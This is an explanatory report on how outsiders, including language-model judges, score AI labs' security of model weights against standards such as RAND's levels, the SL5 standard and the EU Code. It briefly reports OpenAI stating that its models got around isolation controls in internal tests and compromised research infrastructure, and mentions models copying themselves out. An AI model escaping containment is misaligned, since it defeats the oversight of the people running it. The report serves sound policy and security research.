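# Scoring AI labs' compliance with security standards from public evidence, using language models

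## What does it mean to score an AI lab's security from public evidence?

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, and its security is whatever keeps other people from stealing those models or tampering with them. Several public bodies and research institutes have written standards for this security. Each standard sets out controls, which are individual security measures, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to a model. Outsiders can't inspect a lab themselves, so some of them collect public evidence, meaning anything a person can read without special access (the lab's own documents, certificates, filings, court records, news reports). They compare this evidence with a standard and show the result as a coloured grid of labs against requirements. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can now find and score much of the evidence. The grid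 usually shows something narrower than how secure each lab is, even though it looks like a verdict on that. How much narrower depends on what its makers let a score mean.

### What a lab protects, and from whom

A lab's most valuable possession is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to protect weights and called the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels" because they are the product of all its spending on computing power, data and research. At the time, reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief would pay only the running cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points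 out that a thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests and pass the altered copy on to others. Some labs publish their weights deliberately, so those models don't need protection from weight theft.

Most security standards for labs focus on model weights, but labs also have to protect the methods and design know-how behind their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extended RAND's work to this knowledge, which is held in source code, documents and employees' memories. A person can give some of it away in a short conversation. Labs also have to contain their own systems. OpenAI reported in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure.

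RAND sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, up to the best-funded state operations. Its security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the most capable class a lab could withstand. It lists 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, in nine categories. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Others involve no hacking, such as bribing an employee or getting an accomplice hired, and the experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Strong defences in one category do not protect a lab in the other eight, so a scoring grid that covers only a few controls misses most of the ways in.

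Past thefts don't help much in comparing labs' security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a leading model leaked, though a leak need not involve a break-in. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. A lab with no known thefts may therefore have good defences, or it may have failed to detect a theft.

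### Why outsiders want to compare labs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to know whether the safeguards a lab promised exist. When nobody can tell, they write, a careless lab tends to make claims similar to a careful lab's while spending less on precautions, so the market has no reason to prefer the careful lab.

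RAND argues that policymakers need a shared way of telling how a lab's measures translate into actual security, because the theft of a powerful model could harm people who have never dealt with the company. The lab's own security team plans around the company's situation, and much of its information can't responsibly be shared. One lab's score is of little use to policymakers by itself, because if a thief can get an equally dangerous model from any of several labs, the lab with the weakest security matters most.

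### Four things a score may stand for

Take the rule that two people must approve any access to the weights, and suppose that a grid shows a green square for it. The square could stand for any of these:

- The lab promised the control. It wrote that it will require two approvals, perhaps only once its models pass some threshold of danger.
- The lab says it has the control. It wrote, in the present tense, that two people approve every access.
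- The lab has the control. A request with one approval really does fail, on every system that holds a copy of the weights.
- The control works. An intruder who has taken over one employee's account, or has talked a second employee into clicking "approve", still does not get the weights.

A lab can meet any one of these descriptions without meeting the next. Labs sometimes weaken or drop their promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's grading of nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to certain red lines, though those pledges concern safety in general, not security. A lab can also sincerely state that it has a control but overlook a less secure copy of the same data, which is one of the routes on RAND's list. Bad configuration is another, and it can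 defeat a control that everyone at the lab believes is running. Even a correctly implemented control may fail to stop a theft. For these reasons, NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), the US standards agency's guide to managing security risk, has assessors check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome".

Public evidence seldom shows an outsider more than what a lab has promised or what it says it has in place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some developers as committed to securing their weights against cybercrime groups and insiders, and others as having made no public security commitments, which is evidence about promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits OpenAI and Microsoft with stating that they maintain a secure research environment and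 control access to it, which is evidence about what the two companies say they have. Neither kind of statement shows whether a lab's controls would block an action that only one person had approved.

Labs have a decent reason for not saying more. The White House study acknowledges that full openness about how a company protects its weights could undermine the protection. Outside graders therefore have to take a good deal on trust. The Future of Life Institute writes that it cannot verify individual company claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. It also writes that it cannot assess what companies spend on protecting weights, because they rarely disclose it, so it looks instead at how they assess the cybersecurity risks of their AI systems. That is a sensible substitute, but it doesn't measure how well the weights are protected, since a lab could study those risks thoroughly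 and still store its weights insecurely.

Information about a lab's actual security sometimes becomes public by other routes, such as news reports. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, summarized a *Financial Times* story in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 of RAND's five security levels. Such a report counts as public evidence and may be stronger evidence than a page of a lab's own prose, but a reader who has only the report cannot check what the reviewers examined.

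### Evidence grades

A careful grid therefore records, for each lab and control, how fully the evidence meets the requirement and how strong that evidence is (the evidence grade). Three grades cover most of what labs and others publish. The examples in the table are fictional.

| Evidence grade | Fictional example | The most it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | A lab writes in its safety framework (its published policy on the risks it tests for and the safeguards it will apply): "Before we release our next model, two employees will have to approve any access to its weights." | The lab promised the control |
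| Statement that the control is in place | A lab writes in the report that accompanies a new model: "Two employees approve every access to our weights." | The lab says it has the control |
| Outside verification | An audit firm writes that it drew 200 access requests from the lab's logs and found two approvals behind each one. | The lab had the control, on the systems and dates that the firm examined |

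Even the audit firm in the last row has not shown that the control works. To show that, it would have to attack the control, for instance by trying to access the weights with one stolen password, and publish the result.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for keeping the rating and the grade apart, though it rates AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) rather than the security of labs. It gives each of 40 capabilities a rating from 0 to 3 and a separate evidence level, running from documentation to independent testing. A strong safeguard that the developers have only described gets a 3, with the evidence level for documentation. Language models assign the ratings, but a fixed rule sets the evidence level from the source of the supporting quotation. Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents using only their code and documentation.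 No agent could get above two on a scale of seven, because the higher levels require evidence from actual runs. A security grid built on lab documents could use a similar ceiling.

"Outside verification" is a broad grade that includes some weak evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI labs. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, an auditor typically spends a few weeks on a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. They expect audits at the lower two levels to catch some honest mistakes but to be worse at catching deception. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. An audit can also examine the wrong system. Brundage and colleagues note that a company may defend its public product well but leave the storage of its weights comparatively exposed. A genuine certificate for the product would then be irrelevant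 to a question about the weights.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that labs had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. It is unclear how much this will add to the evidence on security, because auditors who monitor model safety need not examine how a lab stores its weights.

### A small heatmap

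Building the grid starts with rewriting each control as an indicator, a question that public evidence can answer. Each cell is one lab's score on one indicator, and a silent cell is one for which nobody found relevant public evidence. The whole grid, with colours for the scores, is called a compliance heatmap. The example below has three fictional labs and four indicators, with words in place of colours and the evidence grade in brackets.

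| Indicator | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must two people approve access to the weights? | Full (promise) | Partial (outside verification) | Silent |
| Does the lab screen staff who can reach the weights? | Full (statement) | Full (statement) | Silent |
| Do hired testers try to break in every year? | Partial (statement) | Full (outside verification) | Full (statement) |
| Does the lab keep its weights off machines with an internet connection? | Full (promise) | Silent | Silent |

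Suppose "full" earns two points, "partial" earns one, and a cell with no public evidence earns none. Lab A then has 7 points, Lab B has 5 and Lab C has 2. But two of Lab A's cells rest on promises. If only a statement or stronger evidence counts, Lab B leads with 5 points and Lab A drops to 3. If only outside verification counts, Lab B has 3 points and the other two have none. The same evidence can therefore put Lab A first or joint last, depending on which kinds count. Lab C could have the best security of the three but publish less about it.

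A language model searches for documents relevant to each indicator, reads them and scores the cells. It acts as a model judge when it assigns a score under a written rubric.

*ES-Trace* (2026) uses a language model to score public documentation in a related area, the ethical sourcing of models that write computer code. It scores the documentation against five fixed evidence questions and compares the results for 26 models as the sources expand from a model's own summary page to third-party documents. In the Future of Life Institute's grid, seven experts give nine companies letter grades across six domains of safety practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists which safeguards developers report for models whose weights anyone can download, but does not grade them. Several rows contain only the words "No Mention", which the paper cautions "does not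 imply no implementation".

### The Oxford mapping

The word "compliance" suggests a legal finding, which Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) declined to make, although they had collected much of the material needed for this kind of scoring. The EU AI Act places legal requirements on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and a Code of Practice translates those requirements into concrete measures. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, the group's study on the site of Oxford's AI governance initiative, covers the sixteen safety and security commitments in the Code's third draft. For each measure, the researchers copied out relevant passages from safety frameworks, model cards (documents that labs publish alongside a model) and other public texts from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They found quotations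 from at least five companies for most measures.

Stelling and colleagues wrote that their report was "not meant to be an indication of legal compliance". They said its purpose was to inform discussion between regulators and companies about which measures already have precedents in the industry. The material supports that purpose well. If five companies have written down something close to a proposed measure, a sixth will find it hard to argue that the measure is outlandish. But this doesn't establish whether any of the five carries out the measure or whether their version would satisfy the law, particularly when the text used for comparison is still a draft.

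Naik and colleagues set a similar limit on their ratings of AI agents. The ratings are for developers deciding what to improve and for reviewers making a first pass over a product's visible safeguards, and the researchers rule out using them as evidence of compliance or in public rankings. Someone could still turn the Oxford excerpts into a heatmap, but a coloured cell would show only that the company has published something relevant to that measure.

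## Which security standards are labs scored against?

The rows of a compliance heatmap come from a standard, and the standards for AI labs differ in what they require. Each of RAND's levels is defined by an attacker that the lab should be able to stop. The SL5 standard lists controls. The EU Code of Practice requires an "adequate" level of protection, California's law SB 53 requires a published description, and the labs' own frameworks mix all of these. An outsider can check a description by reading it and can sometimes find evidence about a control, but finding out whether a particular attacker would fail is much harder.

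### RAND's five levels

RAND gives each of its levels a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND estimates a lab needs to stop that level's attacker. Each benchmark includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop | A few of the measures on RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of who opened the weights |
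| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; a break-in test by an accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
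| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; eight independent layers |

RAND worded SL5 more cautiously than the other levels. A system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 could not yet be reached.

To build the lists, RAND asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each of its 38 routes to the weights would be for each class of attacker. RAND put each measure against a given route into the lowest level whose attacker had a realistic chance of using that route (a score above 1), then adjusted the lists in further rounds of consultation. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed strongly about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 list would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the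 most capable states. So even proof that a lab had every measure on the SL4 list would not settle whether it could stop an SL4 attacker.

RAND warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It meant them to inform security teams' decisions, and it called judging which real systems conform "challenging and even controversial". Part of the trouble is that labs can reach the same goal by different means. At SL3, for instance, RAND suggests three ways to keep authorised staff from copying the weights:

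- They work only through software that the security team has certified as hard to abuse.
- They can run any code they like, but the machine limits how much data can leave it, for example to under 1 percent of the weights' size per year.
- They work on a network with no outside connections.

A lab that chose the data limit would lose points on a row that covers only isolated networks. The internet connection question in the small heatmap above has this fault.

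Other items on RAND's lists would be simple to score if labs published the facts. For example, the SL3 benchmark allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights and at most 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, so a lab would only have to publish two headcounts.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) began turning RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a list of controls. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. They plan for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

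The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. Many of these controls contain blanks that each organisation fills in. An overlay fills some of the blanks for a particular use and adds guidance. Under one control, for example, organisations must use a diverse set of technologies for components they choose. The SL5 overlay fills in this blank with the encryption devices that protect connections between a lab's sites. Data sent between two sites must pass through at least two of these devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product doesn't expose the traffic.

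Version 0.1, a draft from March 2026, has 43 controls in ten families. All come from SP 800-53 except an inventory of suppliers, which comes from NIST's guide to supply chain risk. The draft covers only measures that take a long time to put in place, such as constructing shielded buildings and getting security features designed into chips. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 also needs many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines. A lab could therefore implement all 43 controls and still not meet SL5.

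Some of the 43 controls are precise enough to score. Racks that hold the most sensitive systems must weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels over a stated range of frequencies, and staff in the most sensitive roles must be rescreened every 13 months. Other controls let the lab choose the important number. For example, the standard requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, but each lab sets that limit based on the size of its models and its own view of the threat. An outsider who learned the limit would still need to know both to judge it. Ten controls mostly refer to the supply chain guide, so anyone making a scoring grid would have to write the indicators for them from that document.

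The standard lets a lab's own chief security officer or site manager accredit the lab's secure buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. On the scale of evidence grades, such an accreditation is a lab's statement about itself and shouldn't count as outside verification. Security staff from labs also helped to shape the standard. The acknowledgements include the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though Thiergart and colleagues note that this doesn't imply endorsement. Their involvement probably made the requirements more practical, but it also means that some of the companies being assessed influenced the standard they are scored against.

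A grid scoring labs against this standard would show little compliance today. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the nonprofit that hosts the project, says that current best practices at frontier labs do not reach SL5. For now, the standard is more useful for tracking whether labs have begun the slow preparations than for ranking their security.

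NIST is also drafting overlays for AI systems, and in July 2026 it released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) for public comment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from a proven baseline in this way until there is a standard specific to AI data centres. It also finds that current data centre standards rarely require enough protection against electronic signal leaks, except in classified settings, so a data centre certificate may not show that a lab meets that part of SL5.

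### The EU Code and California's SB 53

The Oxford mapping used the third draft of the EU Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* contains the commitments from the published version. Companies sign the Code voluntarily. Under Commitment 6, they promise "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for their models and physical infrastructure throughout a model's life. Protection is adequate if it makes the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable", and under Commitment 4 the signatories themselves specify what they will accept. Each commitment includes more detailed measures.

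An outsider can therefore score whether a company has published a criterion and described protections that fit it. Scoring whether those protections are adequate would require the company's risk assessment. Signatories report on that assessment to the EU's AI Office, but they commit to publishing only summaries, and only "as necessary". Even full adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company complies with the AI Act.

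Commitment 6 also exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, a lab's older models become exempt without any change in the lab's security. Cells for exempt models need a separate "not applicable" label, because they are neither failures nor silent cells.

SB 53 requires less. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces the law's security clause. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The clause doesn't specify which attackers to defend against, which controls to use or a minimum level of security. It is therefore the easiest of these standards to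 score from public documents, but the least informative about how good the security is, because a lab can satisfy the clause by honestly describing weak protections. The law also requires developers to implement and comply with their frameworks, which is harder to check.

### What the labs' own frameworks promise

METR collected the wording of twelve companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All except the one from the South Korean company Naver cover the security of model weights. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have since replaced the texts METR quotes (Meta's new one is the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*), but the older wording still shows the range of promises a judge has to deal with.

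Several companies promise a security outcome. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Microsoft promises to protect models with a high risk score against most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI says it has already implemented standards sufficient to keep a motivated non-state attacker from stealing its critical model information, but includes nothing in that sentence that a reader could check.

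Amazon's framework is closer to a list of controls. The company encrypts model data with a named method, and its engineers must belong to the right permission group and log in with a hardware token before they can access a model. Cohere, a Canadian developer, lists multifactor login and "just-in-time" access, where staff get permission only when they need it. A scorer can enter these controls directly into a grid. Other promises limit access without saying how many people will have it. NVIDIA would initially restrict access to "essential personnel", and Meta promised to limit access to its most dangerous models to "a small number of experts", with protections against theft as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A scorer can't tell from either description of who gets access whether the company is within RAND's limit of 20 people.

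Many of the promises are also conditional. Magic, a start-up that builds models for writing code, has promised to implement its security measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient in certain dangerous areas. Until then, a lack of evidence for the measures doesn't show that Magic has broken its promise. A scorer has to establish whether a lab has passed its own threshold before deciding what evidence to expect.

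Similar labels can also refer to very different levels of security. At "Security level 2" as defined by G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, even a state-sponsored organisation would be highly unlikely to obtain the model weights, whereas RAND's SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals. A model judge that matched the two by number would make a large error.

Google DeepMind's frameworks refer to RAND's levels directly. An earlier version recommended security controls "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" for some dangerous capabilities. This isn't enough to score the company's compliance with SL2, because it doesn't identify which SL2 measures the company has or plans, and "generally aligned" allows for some to be missing. SL2 is also a modest level, since RAND did not design it to stop insiders.

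The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, the framework replaces SL2 with a new "Security Level 2+" for capabilities that people could misuse. The additions include a dedicated team for insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and simulated attacks that imitate well-resourced adversaries. These are easier to score than the old SL2 wording because each can become an indicator.

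But Google DeepMind's framework requires the company either to secure a model's weights at the recommended level or to "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate", for example because it matches the security of similar models. The company could therefore follow its framework without reaching Level 2+, and matching its competitors would require little if their security were poor. A cell that reads "promises Level 2+" omits this alternative.

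### Why a level is harder to score than a control

Whether a lab is at SL3 depends on what would happen if a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee tried to steal its model weights. Strength on one attack route doesn't make up for weakness on another, so an outsider with good evidence on 37 of RAND's 38 routes still doesn't know the lab's level. With a list of 38 controls, the same gap would leave one control unscored without making the other 37 scores less informative.

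RAND's definitions also use the word "likely" without giving it a number. The feasibility scores behind them are for a single operation, and RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A lab facing those odds would stop almost any single operation but would probably lose its weights over a long enough series of them, so it is unclear whether it has reached the level.

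RAND's experts judged what attackers could do at the time, and RAND expected new insights and tools to make some attacks more accessible. A correct score for a level may therefore also be out of date a year later, even if the lab still has every control in place.

A control is narrower than a security level. For example, a system either rejects a request that only one person has approved or it doesn't, so a lab can state which and an auditor can test it. RAND acknowledged that a fixed list of controls can draw attention away from what a particular organisation needs. That drawback seems acceptable for a grid built on public evidence, since outsiders would mostly have to guess at the levels. The grid can still record that a lab claims to have reached a level, in a separate row marked as a claim.

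### Turning one control into an indicator

The standards differ on which actions need two-person approval to protect the weights. In RAND's SL3 benchmark, several people, including a key executive, must approve each new copy of the full weights, and at least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. The benchmark doesn't require multiple approvals for ordinary reading of the weights, because even authorised staff get no direct access that would let them copy the weights easily. The SL5 standard starts from NIST's "dual authorization" control, which lets each organisation define which actions need two approvals. Thiergart and colleagues emphasise operations that involve the protected models or their encryption keys. They want the system itself to enforce the rule, and they require one of the two people to come from the most heavily vetted group of staff.

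An indicator has to use one version, and a workable one is "Must at least two authorised people approve before anyone can read or copy the full weights of the lab's most capable models?" The rubric below has four scores, and its example sentences are fictional.

| Score | What the public evidence describes | Fictional example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One person can read or copy the full weights alone | "Any senior researcher can download the weights for debugging." |
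| 1 | The lab restricts or logs access, or requires two approvals for something nearby such as code changes, but the evidence mentions no second approver for the weights | "Only staff with a hardware key and a business need can reach our weights." |
| 2 | Two people must approve, but only for some actions or some copies, or the evidence does not show that the system enforces the rule | "Copying our weights to a new data centre takes two approvals." |
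| 3 | Two people must approve every action that reads or copies the full weights, on every copy, and the system blocks anything less | "In every environment, our systems reject a request to read or copy the weights until two people have approved it." |

A cell with no public evidence gets no score, because a 0 requires evidence that the control is missing. The evidence grade is separate from the score, so a lab that has only promised the arrangement in the last row gets "3 (promise)".

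The top score requires enforcement, as both standards do. RAND calls it critical that nobody can get around two-person approval of code, whether through a "force" option or by opening the files directly. Requiring enforcement makes the rubric strict. The earlier example, "Two employees approve every access to our weights", gets a 2 because it doesn't show whether the system would stop an employee who skipped the step. An emergency exception also lowers the score to 2, even if it is sensible. NIST itself tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when they need to respond immediately.

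The judge also needs a description of what doesn't count as meeting a requirement. For example, the SL5 standard requires two authorised people to be present in its most secure rooms at all times. This is not two-person approval, because one of them could copy a file without asking the other, but a hurried reader could confuse the two.

Under the rubric, Amazon, Cohere and Microsoft each score 1 on the passages that METR quotes, which describe restrictions on who can reach the weights but don't mention a second approver. A full assessment would search everything else the companies have published and might well raise those scores. Google DeepMind's cell is still marked silent despite its old phrase about RAND SL2, because two-person approval first appears on RAND's list at SL3. Even a claim to have reached SL3 should not be scored 3, because RAND expects labs to adapt its lists and a lab might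 have met the goal some other way.

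## What have human-scored assessments of the labs found?

Automated scoring of labs is largely modeled on assessments done by people. Three of these assessments have clear rubrics and published numbers. One scores companies on promises they made to the White House, one scores safety frameworks, and one grades safety practices in general. Protecting model weights is a small part of each, so their overall scores are a poor measure of security.

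### The White House commitments

In 2023, the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and a 0 otherwise. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. They left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis, which they considered fairer because it let companies control their own scores.

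They first collected each company's main documents by hand. Then, for each cell, they asked Perplexity, a search service built on language models, what the company had done that might fit the indicator. People read the pages it found and decided the scores.

The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments. According to the abstract, the average for weight security was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it.

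The paper's own tables show 23 percent and ten companies with zero. They differ from the abstract only on Palantir, which gets all three points for weight security in the tables but is counted among the zeros in the abstract. The tables give it those points by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it does not develop frontier models. With three indicators for each of 16 companies, there are 48 possible points. The tables award 11 of them (23 percent), and without Palantir's three the total is 8 (17 percent). Excluding Palantir as "not applicable" would give 8 points out of 45, or 18 percent, which seems the fairest figure. The shorter conference version of the study has the same inconsistency.

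Default points also explain much of the best result. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many received those points because they make no models that produce either. The eight companies that make such models averaged 84 percent.

### What earned a point for weight security

The weight-security commitment became three indicators. The table leaves out Palantir's default points.

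| Indicator | What earned the point | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for the weights | Security controls that specifically protect model weights. General good practice in cybersecurity did not count | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Insider threat detection | A programme to detect insider threats that covers the company's models or AI services | Anthropic |
| Limited access to the weights | Only authorised staff who need the weights for their role can reach them. Limits on access to data or code did not count | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

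Every point rests on the company's own words, so none is graded higher than a company statement that the control is in place. Some of the evidence is weaker. Anthropic got its point for a secure environment because it said it was "implementing" two-person controls and other measures to protect its weights, which could mean that the work was unfinished. OpenAI gave more specific evidence, describing a service called AccessManager that manages internal access to sensitive resources, including model weights.

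The other 37 cells are zeros. Judging by the researchers' printed reasons, they found nothing relevant for about 23 of these cells and relevant but insufficient evidence for the other 14. Cohere, for example, pointed to SOC 2, a common type of audit report on a company's general security controls. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to clients but did not clearly disclose that they use the same practices on their own models. Meta had stated an intention to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of doing so.

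None of the 37 zeros is based on evidence that a control is missing. The rubric for two-person approval in the previous section gives a 0 only when there is such evidence. Under that rule, the 23 cells where the researchers found nothing would be marked silent, and the published grid would have large gaps instead of appearing to show widespread failure.

The researchers' distinction between protecting weights and protecting other things is also hard to apply consistently. Cohere wrote that only authorised employees who need it for their role can reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools. Cohere got no point, because access to cloud infrastructure is not access to weights. Google got the point for access controls that admit only necessary personnel, although the printed reason doesn't mention weights either. Google's document may be more specific than the summary of it, but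 a reader can't tell from the two reasons why the scores differ. The reason given for Meta's zero on access to weights is also word for word the reason for its zero on insider threats, which looks like a copying error. If human scores like these are used as an answer key for a model judge, some of the answers will probably be wrong.

For indicators that concern a particular model, the researchers scored each company on its flagship. Meta's was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download, so evidence that Meta guards them matters little. Because the commitment covers proprietary and unreleased weights, it would have been more useful to assess how Meta protects its models before release.

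### Twelve safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Lily Stelling, who also led the Oxford mapping, and her colleagues did the work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a score, quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

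The scores are much lower than in the White House study. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would still score only 51 percent.

Percentages from the two studies can't be compared directly because the studies used different standards. In the White House study, Anthropic scored 80 percent and Cohere 43 percent, but the researchers deliberately gave credit for modest steps. Stelling and colleagues used established risk management in high-risk industries as their benchmark, and they suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The lower scores in their study therefore don't mean that companies got worse.

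Security falls under "risk treatment", one of the four dimensions of the SaferAI rubric. This dimension has three parts:

- Containment measures are the security controls that stop people from stealing a model, or the model from copying itself out of the company's systems.
- Deployment measures prevent misuse by the model's users, for example by filtering what it produces.
- Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model is safe when the other measures are not enough.

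The median score for risk treatment was 21 percent, and the hypothetical best company would score 54 percent. A framework that is strong on containment and weak on misuse could get the same total as one with the opposite strengths, so neither number is a security score.

The criteria Stelling and colleagues use to judge frameworks are more useful for a security grid than the totals. They look for paired thresholds, so that a model that reaches a defined level of danger must also have a defined level of protection. The company should explain why that protection keeps the remaining risk within a limit it has stated in advance, and commit to pausing development or deployment if it can't provide the protection. A scorer could use such a framework to determine when to expect evidence of a control and how strong the control has to be.

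Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, and companies tend to promise to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them, which leaves outsiders nothing to check in the meantime. Vagueness may also reduce a lab's legal risk. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A broken promise to require two-person approval for every copy of a model's weights would be easier to prove than a broken promise of "appropriate" security.

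They also acknowledge that they assess whether a company has made a commitment, not how good it is, so a company with inadequate security plans could still score high on containment.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute used a much wider range of evidence for its Summer 2026 index. Its staff collected company documents, news reports, test results and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026, and sorted them under 37 indicators. Each of the seven outside experts then graded the domains that matched their expertise. They graded the companies against absolute standards rather than against each other, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

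| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

The letter grade exaggerates a small difference in score. OpenAI missed a C+, which is worth 2.3 points, by 0.02. The report's tables give OpenAI a C, though its text gives a C+. OpenAI's overall score would have reached about 2.3 if two in five of the experts who graded a single domain had graded it one step higher there.

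Security has very little influence on these grades. It appears mainly under risk treatment, one of four indicators in the safety frameworks domain, which is one of six domains. If the experts had weighted the indicators equally, risk treatment would make up about 4 percent of the overall grade, and security is only part of risk treatment. A policymaker who used the overall ranking to decide which lab's weights were safest would be relying almost entirely on factors other than security.

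The evidence that the institute gave its experts is more informative. For example, it shows that Google DeepMind, which sets Security Level 2+ for misuse, recommends RAND's SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate that research. At least one expert credited the company for this mapping. But the mapping refers to RAND's security goals and principles, not its lists of measures, so a scorer still can't tell from the level which individual controls it calls for.

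Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company recommends for the whole industry from what it commits to doing itself. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of their weights won't make small groups significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own commitments are less ambitious. For models that could help to produce known types of chemical or biological weapons, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. For models that could automate research, its commitments include exploring new approaches to security. A judge that read the recommendation as a commitment would give Anthropic too much credit.

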